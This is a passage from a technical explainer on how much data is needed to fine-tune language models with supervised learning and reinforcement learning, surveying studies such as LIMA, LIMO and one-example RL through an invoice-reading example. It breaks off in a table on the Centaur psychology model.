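Each choice requires a pool that contains an unlabelled ad near the middle of the gap. By the 20th choice the gap is about two millionths wide, so the learner needs around a million ads in the pool to find one inside it. Selection therefore replaces labelled data with unlabelled data, and the pool has to double for each further label.

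A perceptron is a simple classifier that adds up N weighted features and labels an example by whether the total is positive. With P random training examples, its error eventually falls in proportion to N/P. If the developer keeps only the examples closest to the true boundary between the two labels, the error can fall exponentially with the number kept, provided the fraction kept shrinks as the pool grows. If the developer always keeps the closest 20%, for instance, the error eventually goes back to following a power law.

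When the pool is small, easy examples are more useful to keep than hard ones, because the learner doesn't yet know roughly where the decision boundary is. Selecting hard examples also requires the developer to judge which ones are near the boundary without knowing where it is, and if that judgment is imperfect, the gains eventually stop being exponential.

No fine-tuning experiment covered here shows an exponential curve. Google compared only two kinds of dataset, which isn't enough to measure a slope. In the NaturalThoughts experiments, selected questions no longer did better than random ones at the largest dataset size.

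Selecting only by difficulty can also fill a dataset with near-copies of the same hard case. In *Introducing GIST*, Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach (2026) present an algorithm that balances an example's usefulness against its similarity to those already chosen, though they designed it for ordinary training rather than fine-tuning.

Someone building an invoice reader could apply the idea by running a first version over the archive and looking for near-identical layouts from which it extracts different fields. A bookkeeper would check those invoices first. Checking some random invoices as well would be sensible, because this method wouldn't catch a mistake the model makes consistently, such as always reading a delivery date as the due date.

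### A thousand examples

Small curated datasets had attracted attention two years before Google's post. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA into a general assistant with 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from online forums and how-to articles and wrote nearly all the rest themselves. Crowd workers rated the resulting model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset.

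Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to answer in. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different datasets of 2,000 examples each. Filtering forum answers for quality raised the average rating by about half a point on a six-point scale, and varied forum questions worked better than uniform how-to questions.

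Experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues showed that preference ratings are a weak test of whether answers are right. A dataset of a thousand examples also contains few examples of rare situations. Only 13 of the examples in LIMA showed how to handle harmful requests. When Zhou and colleagues tried 30 sensitive prompts, the model responded safely to 80% of them, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. An invoice dataset could similarly have too few examples of credit notes or unusual currencies.

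Researchers then extended the approach from chat to mathematics. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 problems with detailed solutions. The model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. An earlier model fine-tuned on about a hundred times as many examples scored 6.5% and 59.2%. A similar project, s1, by Muennighoff and colleagues, used 1,000 examples and scored 50% on AIME 2024, or 57% when the researchers made the model reason for longer. Both projects started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

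The hundredfold comparison is a little unfair because the solutions differed in kind as well as number. Ye and colleagues chose solutions with long reasoning, and they argue that the extra reasoning is essential to the result. A model trained only on short solutions could do badly on AIME no matter how many there were.

Larger datasets have also produced better scores. Huang and Guo (2025), in *Input-Time Scaling*, retrained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the LIMO data and measured 61.0% on AIME 2024 but only 40.0% on AIME 2025. They suspect that such gaps arise because some of the older test problems leaked into training data. The OpenThoughts3 student reached 53.3% on AIME 2025 with less than a quarter of the parameters and about 1,500 times as many examples. The AceReason-Nemotron scores were still rising at 2.2 million examples. A few hundred examples can greatly improve a strong model, but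 they don't appear to be enough for it to reach its best performance.

### The data behind a small dataset

The final count of 817 problems excludes a lot of data and computing used to select them. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and discarded every one that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. They then had stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, try the rest repeatedly and kept only those the models often failed. Finally, they balanced the subjects and removed problems that tested the same idea. The developer of a specialised business tool is unlikely to have tens of millions of candidate examples, or a model that can already do the work.

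Ye and colleagues argue that the number of fine-tuning examples a model needs depends mainly on how much of the necessary knowledge it already has from pretraining, and much less on how difficult the task is. They point out that Llama 3's developers used 3.7 trillion pretraining tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, about twice the total training data of Llama 2. Reinforcement learning experiments that improve a model with a single training problem are consistent with this view.

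In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One model saw only general text, mathematics and code. For the others, worked reasoning problems made up 20% of the data. Doubling the fine-tuning data raised the first model's average score from 26.6% to 34.0%, but the weakest of the others scored 37.3% without the extra data. The best, which had seen the largest and most varied set of problems in pretraining, reached 51.0%. A developer who starts with the wrong base model may therefore need much more than twice the fine-tuning data to catch up.

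A small number of human labels can also be used to build a very large dataset. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes another Google system, which detects ads that become offensive next to a particular search query. For example, an ad for a night-out dress is harmless, but not when it appears in a search for dresses for an eight-year-old's graduation. Google fine-tuned a large Gemini model on human-labelled data, including several thousand borderline cases that a search program found by looking for ads similar to known offensive ones.

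That model was too slow to check about 100 billion query-ad pairs a day, so Google used it to label data for a much smaller, faster model. The small model learned only from these labels, which included millions of borderline cases. In a live test, it cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80%. Both several thousand human-labelled borderline examples and millions of machine-labelled ones are accurate counts of the data this system needed. Comparing it with Google's other ad classifier therefore requires knowing which model the count refers to and who or what labelled the examples.

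### Training longer on fewer examples

A developer can also get more from the same examples by training on them more times. LIMA and LIMO both used 15 passes, although Zhou and colleagues kept a version of LIMA from between the 5th and 10th. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repetition in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fixed the number of training steps at 51,200 and varied the number of different examples, so smaller sets were repeated more often. The examples were long worked answers to mathematics, coding and general questions. The table shows average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

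| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher, depending on the test, after training on 400 examples 128 times than after training on 51,200 examples once. Kopiczko and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best for the single pass, so the learning rate can't explain the difference. The two Qwen models peaked after 8 and 16 passes and then got worse. Scores stopped improving at about the point where a model could predict almost every token of its training answers, so developers can use that point to decide when to stop training.

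Much of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. After one pass, the Olmo model completed 24% of its answers before reaching the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. Its single-pass score on GPQA was 11.5%, less than half the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, because a response cut off before its answer earns no credit. Invoice records are short and always end the same way, so a model trained to read invoices would probably learn to stop within a few hundred examples, and it would not gain this part of the benefit from more passes.

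In the Olmo experiments, loss on unseen answers rose with every extra pass even as test scores improved, so they don't necessarily conflict with the tests by O'Neill and colleagues, in which new examples always reduced loss more than repeated ones. A model can solve a mathematics problem correctly with reasoning that differs from the reference answer, and its loss on that reference will then be high. An invoice has one correct record, so loss should track accuracy more closely, and the findings of O'Neill and colleagues are probably the better guide.

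Kopiczko and colleagues also held the amount of training fixed, so more examples always meant fewer passes over the data. A developer who can train for longer can add examples without reducing the passes. In the paper's second experiment, the researchers trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions written by a small teacher model and a larger one, and those results can be compared with the number of passes held constant.

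| Passes | Different examples | Teacher with 0.6 billion parameters | Teacher with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 800 | 11.4% | 25.4% |
| 8 | 3,200 | 10.4% | 33.3% |
| 16 | 400 | 20.6% | 26.1% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 20.8% | 35.5% |
| 32 | 200 | 21.6% | 24.5% |
| 32 | 800 | 20.2% | 30.1% |

Four times as many examples added 6 to 9 points with the better teacher and nothing with the weak one. Repetition was therefore a good use of a fixed computing budget, but it did not replace the need for more good examples. A developer should probably make several passes over the existing data first, then buy more if scores on unseen invoices are still rising.

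### When more examples lower the score

Huang and Guo report a case in which fine-tuning on 1,000 examples gave better results than fine-tuning on 15,000. They drew both sets from the mathematics part of OpenThoughts3 and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each. They also placed a short description of an invented person, often irrelevant to the mathematics, before some of the problems, and tried every combination of four such settings in training and testing. The best combination for the small set scored 76.7% on AIME 2024 and 70.0% on AIME 2025. The best scores for the large set were 66.7% and 60.0%.

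Each AIME has 30 questions, so the best scores differ by three questions per exam, and each score comes from a single run. But the large set also did worse on average across all the combinations, which makes it less likely that the difference is luck alone.

Huang and Guo suggest that the larger set reinforced misleading patterns because it contains many answers to the same questions. A simpler explanation is the training schedule, which they report as 240 steps of 48 examples, or 11,520 examples in total. If both runs used this schedule, the model went through the small set about 11 times but never finished the large one. The comparison would then show again that repetition helps when the number of training steps is fixed, but it would reveal little about what 15,000 examples could do with enough training.

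Their experiments also cast some doubt on the value of elaborate data selection. Without the invented people, 1,000 lightly filtered examples from OpenThoughts3 did better than the 817 from LIMO on all four tests, scoring 50.0% against 40.0% on AIME 2025 and 66.7% against 53.5% on GPQA. The solutions in OpenThoughts3 came from QwQ-32B, which Guha and colleagues had found to be an unusually good teacher. A good source of answers may have mattered more than finding the best 817 questions among tens of millions. However, Huang and Guo found that the more carefully selected data helped weaker models on easier questions.

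Akter and colleagues found a clearer example of extra data doing harm. They took a model whose pretraining had included about 200 billion tokens of reasoning problems of mixed quality, and fine-tuned it on more problems from the same collection. Doubling the fine-tuning data lowered its mathematics score from 28.4% to 23.5%. Science and code scores rose slightly, so the overall average barely moved. Since this model had already learned from much of the collection, it had little new to learn from the extra problems. For the model pretrained without reasoning problems, doubling a different, higher-quality dataset had raised the mathematics score by 14 points.

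Keeping only problems with answers longer than 4,096 tokens worked far better than doubling the data. The mathematics score rose to 61.0%, and the average across all subjects rose from 32.8% to 42.7%. Some of the gain may come from having more text per example. However, the score for following instructions fell from 57.6% to 39.9%, and long answers would be worse training data for a model that has to produce a terse record in a fixed format.

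For some tasks, training data can be useful even when its answers are wrong. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and after 16 passes it did better on AIME 2024 and GPQA than a model trained on correct solutions, though slightly worse on AIME 2025. They suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems, where the teacher's reasoning was still worth learning from. An invoice record with a wrong total offers no such benefit, so for that kind of task, better data means accurate records and realistic variety.

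### Choosing a starting size

In 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning guide required at least 10 examples and recommended starting with 50 carefully made ones to see whether the model improved. Fifty may be enough to teach a strong model the layout of an invoice record. If the model doesn't improve, that doesn't mean fine-tuning won't work, because the model may still be in the slow phase that Lin and colleagues described.

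Judging from the ad classifier, a developer could decide when to stop adding data by measuring how often human labellers disagree. Before buying thousands of records, the developer could have two bookkeepers independently read the same few hundred invoices. If they disagree on 3% of them, a model that differs from either bookkeeper about 3% of the time is close to the limit of what those labels can measure. Settling the disagreements would then probably be a better use of the bookkeepers' time than labelling more invoices.

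## Data needs when the model learns from its own attempts

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning uses the bookkeeper's records only to mark answers that the model wrote itself. Most of the studies below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. With one invoice, it works like this:

1. The developer gives the model the invoice and an instruction, which together form the prompt.
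2. The model writes several answers, say 16. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
3. A checker scores each answer, for example 1 if every field matches the record and 0 otherwise.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
5. The program adjusts the weights so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in the others become less likely.

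If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that invoice on that pass.

### Prompts, attempts and tokens

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 invoices as prompts, and the model makes 16 attempts at each one on each of 20 passes, for a total of 3.2 million attempts. If each attempt is a 100-token record with no reasoning, the model writes 320 million tokens. If it also reasons for 10,000 tokens before each record, it writes about 32 billion. A paper could report the number of prompts, attempts or tokens as the amount of training data, but the bookkeeper only had to check 10,000 records.

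The number of problems and the number of attempts differ just as widely in published work. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Their longest run with that model made 7,400 updates of 2,048 attempts each, or about 15 million attempts in total. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt a single problem about 2 million times.

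| Run | Different prompts | Passes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice example | 10,000 | 20 | 3.2 million |
| Khatri and colleagues, longest 8B run | 52,000 | about 18 | 15 million |
| Wang and colleagues, full set | 1,209 | about 165 | 1.6 million |
| Wang and colleagues, one problem | 1 | 256,000 | 2 million |

(The 18 passes assume 16 attempts per problem. They are also an average, because Khatri and colleagues dropped problems that the model had mastered.)

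For tasks that take many steps, such as repairing software, each prompt also needs an environment, in this case a working copy of the program with tests to run. Building an environment can take far longer than writing a question, so the number of different prompts affects the budget even more.

### New prompts or more passes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured the returns to more prompts. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, running each set-up three times. Their "loss" L is the share of 500 unseen problems that the model gets wrong, and they fitted it with

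log L = −k(N) × log D + E(N)

k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

D is the amount of training data and N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets the height of each model's curve. The data exponent k(N) grows with the size of the model but can never exceed K, and it reaches half of K when the model has N₀ parameters. For the base models, a fit to sizes up to 32 billion gave K = 0.163 and N₀ = 17 billion, and it predicted the curve of the 72-billion-parameter model closely. Those values imply the following:

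| Parameters | Data exponent | Errors removed by doubling the data | Data needed to remove 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.013 | 0.9% | 2,900 times |
| 7 billion | 0.048 | 3% | 9 times |
| 14 billion | 0.074 | 5% | 4 times |
| 32 billion | 0.106 | 7% | 2.7 times |
| 72 billion | 0.132 | 9% | 2.2 times |

The advantage of size shrinks as models grow. Even an infinitely large model would remove only 11% of its errors with each doubling, which is close to the rate Zhang and colleagues found for translation with full fine-tuning. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models, but with a lower K.

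Measuring error rate understates how much small models improve. A model that doubles its score from 6% to 12% has learned a lot, but its error rate falls only from 94% to 88%. The formula also has no minimum error rate, so it predicts a perfect score with enough data.

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues tried an S-shaped formula that does have a floor. Using the first 30% of each model's training, they estimated that models with 3 to 72 billion parameters would need about 3,600 to 5,900 problems to achieve half of the possible improvement, with no clear trend by size. So for this kind of mathematics, most of the benefit seems to come from thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of problems.

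Many of the training problems can be repeats. In a study presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2026, Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and used smaller sets of problems more often. The final error rate hardly changed up to 25 uses per problem, but at 100 uses the model was clearly overfitting. At 25 uses each, a training run of 50,000 problems would need only 2,000 different ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that the total volume of training matters more than the number of unique problems.

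Repetition probably does less harm here than in supervised fine-tuning because the model writes new attempts on every pass and so never trains on quite the same text twice. But the smaller sets in this experiment kept the full set's range of difficulty, and the test problems came from the same source as the training problems. More passes over two thousand invoices from three suppliers would not prepare a model for invoices from a fourth.

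The developer can also ask for more attempts per prompt. Tan and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16 and 32 attempts per problem with 7-billion-parameter models. For the same number of problems, more attempts gave a lower error rate, but fewer attempts worked better when compute was limited. Khatri and colleagues fixed the total number of attempts in each update, so more attempts per problem meant fewer problems in each update. Going from 8 to 32 attempts per problem barely changed their results. Within these ranges, a developer who is short of invoices can partly compensate by having the model try each one more often.

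### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the outcome of a long run from its early part. They used 1,000 problems held out of training and fitted the share of correct attempts with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. (The fits mostly leave out the first pass through the problems, when the score jumps.)

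For the longest run, the fitted ceiling was 64.5%, B was 1.70 and M was about 10,900 GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. By that formula, the model makes 80% of its total gain by 25,000 GPU-hours, 93% by 50,000 and 98% by 100,000. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the actual scores followed it closely up to 100,000.

A power law fitted to the same early data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out more of the early results lowered the predicted ceiling to 74%, which was still too high. These errors are a reason not to extend the simple formula from Tan and colleagues far beyond the data it was fitted to.

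*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears late, beyond the reach of most training budgets. Until then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve that levels off. In the paper's experiments, forecasts of mathematics scores were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but forecasts for coding and planning varied more.

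A model's performance can plateau for reasons other than a lack of data. Khatri and colleagues raised the plateau several times without adding problems. In an early version of their method, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. In the finished version, letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 61% to 64.5%, and switching to a larger Llama model raised it to 71%. Repeated runs differed by up to about 2 points, so these gains are probably real. Khatri and colleagues didn't vary the number of problems, so their results don't show how much new ones would have helped.

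### Training on a single problem

The result from Wang and colleagues seems to suggest that a model needs hardly any data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, on one geometry problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, produced scores of 73.6% and 35.9% respectively.

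Training on the single problem saved no compute, since both runs made between 1.5 and 2.1 million attempts. Wang and colleagues also found that problem by training on all 1,209 problems in the larger set and noting which had the most variable scores. This selection wasn't essential, though, because many problems that ranked low on the same measure raised the MATH-500 score by about 30 points or more.

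One of the successful problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model already answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts, and the exact value is about 12.699. The dataset's reference answer, 12.8, is slightly off. Training can't have taught the model much about solving this problem, so it must have improved something else.

Much of that gain came from a change in how the model finished its answers. Wang and colleagues trained it on the wind problem again but rewarded any answer that the checker could read, right or wrong. The MATH-500 score reached 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when they rewarded only correct answers. So about 29 of the 37 points gained required no information about which answers were correct. Training on the full set with the reward for readable answers gave a similar score, 65.0%.

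Putting the answer in the right place explained only part of the improvement. When a second model judged whether a response contained the correct answer anywhere, the scores hardly changed, so the trained model was reaching the right answer more often. Wang and colleagues noticed that the original model repeated itself at the end of up to 40% of its responses, and learning to stop could account for much of the improvement. They also raised the score to 63.4% by encouraging more varied output for 20 steps, without rewarding answers.

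The remaining 7 points or so are harder to explain as formatting, and they suggest that practice on one problem can help a model use mathematics it already knows. But the result is weaker on other models:

| Model | Measure | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 36.0% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 3.2% | 43.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 40.8% | 45.8% | 43.2% |
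| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Average of six tests | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |

The last model had already learned to reason at length from another model's solutions. When trained on one problem, it began to get worse after about 100 steps, while with 4 or 16 problems it kept improving for longer. The general-purpose Qwen model, which had less mathematical training, also did clearly better with more problems.

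*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the idea beyond mathematics. It reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked better still. Some of the improvement could also come from better habits, such as finishing an answer properly, which help in every subject. For an invoice reader, one invoice might be enough to teach the layout of the record, but it couldn't teach the model how an unfamiliar supplier marks a credit note.

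### How much information a score carries

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gives a reason to expect reinforcement learning to need a lot of compute. He compares how much information a model can receive for each token it processes.

In pretraining, the model learns from every token of text. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Once the model can predict text fairly well, each new token gives it less information, which Ord puts at about 3 bits. As a check, he takes rough figures for GPT-4 of 10^12 parameters, which can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, and 10^13 training tokens. Dividing the storage by the number of tokens also gives about 3 bits per token.

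In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, the model receives at most 1 bit per attempt, however long the attempt is:

| Tokens per attempt | Most information per token | Pretraining's advantage, at 3 bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 bits | 300 times |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 bits | 30,000 times |
| 1 million | 0.000001 bits | 3 million times |

Ord considers 10,000 tokens typical of early reasoning models and about a million plausible for the longest tasks models could do in 2025. A bare invoice record is closer to the first row. Even so, the 3.2 million attempts in the invoice example could provide at most 3.2 million bits, about as much as pretraining could provide with 1.1 million tokens.

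A pass/fail score gives a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 99% success rate, the result is so predictable that a score gives only about 0.08 bits on average. Making an already reliable invoice reader even more reliable therefore takes especially many attempts.

Reinforcement learning seems to require training only a small number of parameters, which is consistent with a low limit on the information it provides. Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) used LoRA in *Learning from Less*, citing evidence that it matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even when the adapter is small.

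Ord raises several objections to his own argument. The calculation gives only the most a model could learn, and pretraining may fall much further short of its maximum than reinforcement learning does. A score can also give partial credit. One that counts how many of ten invoice fields are right has 11 possible values, so it can carry up to 3.5 bits. Some information is also more valuable, since a developer cares whether an invoice record is correct but usually not about the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

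The single-problem experiments strengthen that last objection. Before step 100, the model was already solving its geometry problem almost every time, so later training scores carried very little information. Its average test score still rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Some of this gain probably came from the part of the training that encouraged varied output, but the number of bits in the training scores was a poor predictor of how much the model improved.

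Ord attributes the success of reinforcement learning to its teaching narrow skills in depth, and says it does little for breadth. The results from Tan and colleagues fit that explanation. Training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but did little for code or science, and it made some of the larger models worse at logic puzzles. This lack of breadth is a serious drawback for a general assistant but matters much less to a company that only wants its invoices read correctly, although the company still has to pay for all the model's attempts.

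### When the model rarely succeeds

Since a group of attempts teaches nothing when the scores are all the same, a prompt's value depends on how often the model already gets it right. With 16 independent attempts, the chance of getting a mixture is as follows:

| Success rate on one attempt | Chance of both right and wrong answers among 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
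| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model needs about 1,000 attempts on average to get one correct answer. More attempts per prompt help when the success rate is 1%, where 128 attempts would produce at least one success 72% of the time, but they can't help if the true rate is zero. When Wang and colleagues trained on a problem that was too hard for the model, its MATH-500 score rose by only 9 points, which was less than the gain they got with no reward for answers.

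Prompts also become less useful for training as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling by permanently removing any problem that the model had solved in at least 90% of attempts. A developer may therefore need new, harder invoices late in training even if the original set was large.

Bauer and colleagues tested how the mix of difficulty in a small dataset affects training. They wrote programs that generate three kinds of problem: counting numbers that meet certain conditions, answering questions about graphs (networks of points and lines), and tracking objects on a grid. Ten language models tried every problem. A problem counted as easy if more than two-thirds of the models solved it, and hard if at least two-thirds failed. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on 100, 200 or 500 problems, which were either all easy or an even mix of easy, medium and hard.

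| Task and training mix | Before training | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3% | 21.9% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3% | 44.2% | 43.4% | 35.5% |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.5% |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 34.0% |
| Grid, easy | 26.1% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Grid, mixed | 26.1% | 56.6% | 54.3% | 55.7% |

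On counting, training on 100 mixed problems worked as well as training on 500 easy ones, which is the basis for the paper's claim that mixing can make data up to five times as efficient. On the grid problems, 100 mixed problems matched 200 easy ones, so mixing made the data about twice as efficient. On graphs, the easy sets did better than the mixed ones at every size.

The output limit explains much of the graph result. The model could write at most 2,048 tokens, and on larger graphs it often ran out before reaching an answer. In the mixed graph sets, the checker could not extract an answer from 67 to 73% of attempts. Those hard problems may have been solvable, but the model seldom finished an answer that could earn a reward.

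There are other reasons to doubt the fivefold figure. Bauer and colleagues ran each set-up once, and the counting and grid tests had only 200 questions each, so differences of a few points could be luck. For counting with mixed problems, the paper's text also gives accuracies 4 to 7 points higher than its results table, though the pattern is much the same. All the runs on a given task had the same number of training steps, so the model practised each problem in a set of 500 a fifth as much as each problem in a set of 100. That may be why the counting score fell when the mixed set grew to 500 problems. The model was still improving on its validation problems when training stopped.

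If the model almost never succeeds, the developer has to raise its success rate some other way before reinforcement learning can start. Sometimes an example in the prompt is enough. When Wang and colleagues put the wind problem and a solution generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B in that model's prompt, its MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. Easier problems and partial credit can also provide some early rewards.

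Otherwise, the usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which can far outnumber the prompts. Before their reinforcement learning runs, Khatri and colleagues fine-tuned the model with about four passes over roughly 8 billion tokens of worked solutions, for a total of 32 billion tokens. Because they had discarded solutions longer than 12,000 tokens, they must have used at least 650,000 demonstrations, compared with the 52,000 problems the study lists for reinforcement learning.

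Most of those demonstrations taught long mathematical reasoning, which an invoice reader may not need. To find out what it does need, the developer could have the model try a few hundred invoices 16 times each. Invoices that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others are ready for reinforcement learning. Where all 16 attempts fail, the bookkeeper should first check the record, because a correct answer earns no reward if the record is wrong. If the records are right, the developer can write small batches of demonstrations for those kinds of invoice, repeating the test after each batch until the model gets some of those invoices right.

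## Narrow models that needed millions of examples

A few thousand invoices can be enough to fine-tune a current language model because it has already learned roughly how to read one. Some specialised systems that trained on millions or even billions of examples seem to be counterexamples. To judge whether they are, we need to know what each network had learned beforehand and whether anyone tried a smaller dataset.

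How much data a narrow model needs depends largely on what the examples have to provide. If the model already has the skill, the examples only have to draw it out by showing the format and standard of a good answer. The mathematics models that improved so much with 817 or 1,000 worked solutions fit this description.

If the model lacks facts it needs, such as a company's account codes, the training data has to contain every one of them, because one code can't be predicted from the others. The amount of data needed therefore grows with the number of facts.

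The task may also use a kind of data that was rare in pretraining, such as a notation for chess positions. The model then has to learn from the task data some of what it would normally learn in pretraining (Barnett's transfer gap is large), and the dataset may have to approach the size of a pretraining corpus.

One project can involve all of these. An invoice reader mostly uses reading skills the model already has, but it may also need a few thousand supplier codes that appear nowhere on the web.

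### Teaching a model new facts

If the training data contains the sentence "Payments to Harlow Ltd go to account 4417" only once, training makes "4417" more likely after those particular words. The model may still fail to produce the account number when given an invoice with Harlow's letterhead, or to name Harlow when asked which supplier uses account 4417. Memorising the sentence is enough to lower the loss on it. If the fact appears in many different wordings, learning the link between Harlow and the account becomes an easier way to predict them all than memorising each one.

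Fine-tuned models often fail even on examples they trained on. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned training examples into multiple-choice questions and asked each fine-tuned model every question five times. They counted an example as unlearned if the model got all five answers wrong (accuracy below 20%). Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples were unlearned. With four options, random guessing would get all five wrong only 24% of the time, so the test could overlook many examples that the model barely knew.

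Missing background knowledge was one cause. For each entity the base model didn't know, Xue and colleagues collected about 20 related documents from sources such as Wikidata and Google Search. They mixed these documents with four times as much general text, continued the model's pretraining on the mixture, then repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by 9.4 to 14.1%. Extra passes over the original fine-tuning data helped only slightly.

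This supports giving the model varied material about a new subject, but it doesn't show how much is needed, because Xue and colleagues didn't compare 20 documents with 5 or 100. The documents also contained definitions and related facts, so some of the benefit may have come from that added information rather than from restating the same fact.

A company with 5,000 suppliers and ten facts about each has 50,000 facts to teach a model. If each fact had to be stated in 20 ways, the training data would need a million statements, even though the invoices would be no harder to read. A language model could write most of the rewordings, but it would usually be simpler to keep the facts in a database and put the relevant ones in the prompt.

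Other unlearned examples had causes that more data wouldn't necessarily fix. Some training examples contradicted each other, and keeping them in separate batches raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points. Training for longer on datasets that needed it added just under 2 points.

### Centaur and its ten million choices

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. In one common type, a participant chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, and the model predicts each choice from the instructions and everything that has happened so far.

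In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B with QLoRA. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on unseen participants from 0.58 to 0.44. Models that psychologists had designed for the individual experiments averaged 0.56, so Llama was almost as good as those models before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore seems mainly to have drawn out and adjusted an ability Llama already had.

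Each person's session forms a single training document, so the same dataset could count as 60,000 examples. It has about 254 million tokens, or 0.02% of what the rule of twenty tokens per parameter would give for a model this size. The data took a lot of work to create, since people had to sit through the experiments, but Binz and colleagues only had to transcribe published results into ordinary language. They trained for one pass over the data and found that longer training led to overfitting.

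In a later study, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned models on between one-sixteenth and all of the Psych-101 training set. The full training set has roughly 9.6 million choices, because Binz and colleagues had reserved a tenth of the participants for testing. The figures in the table are calculated from the gains that Oh and Gobet report for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose loss before fine-tuning was 0.647.

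| Share of training data | Choices, roughly | Participants per experiment, on average | Loss | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 600,000 | 21 | 0.555 | 67% |
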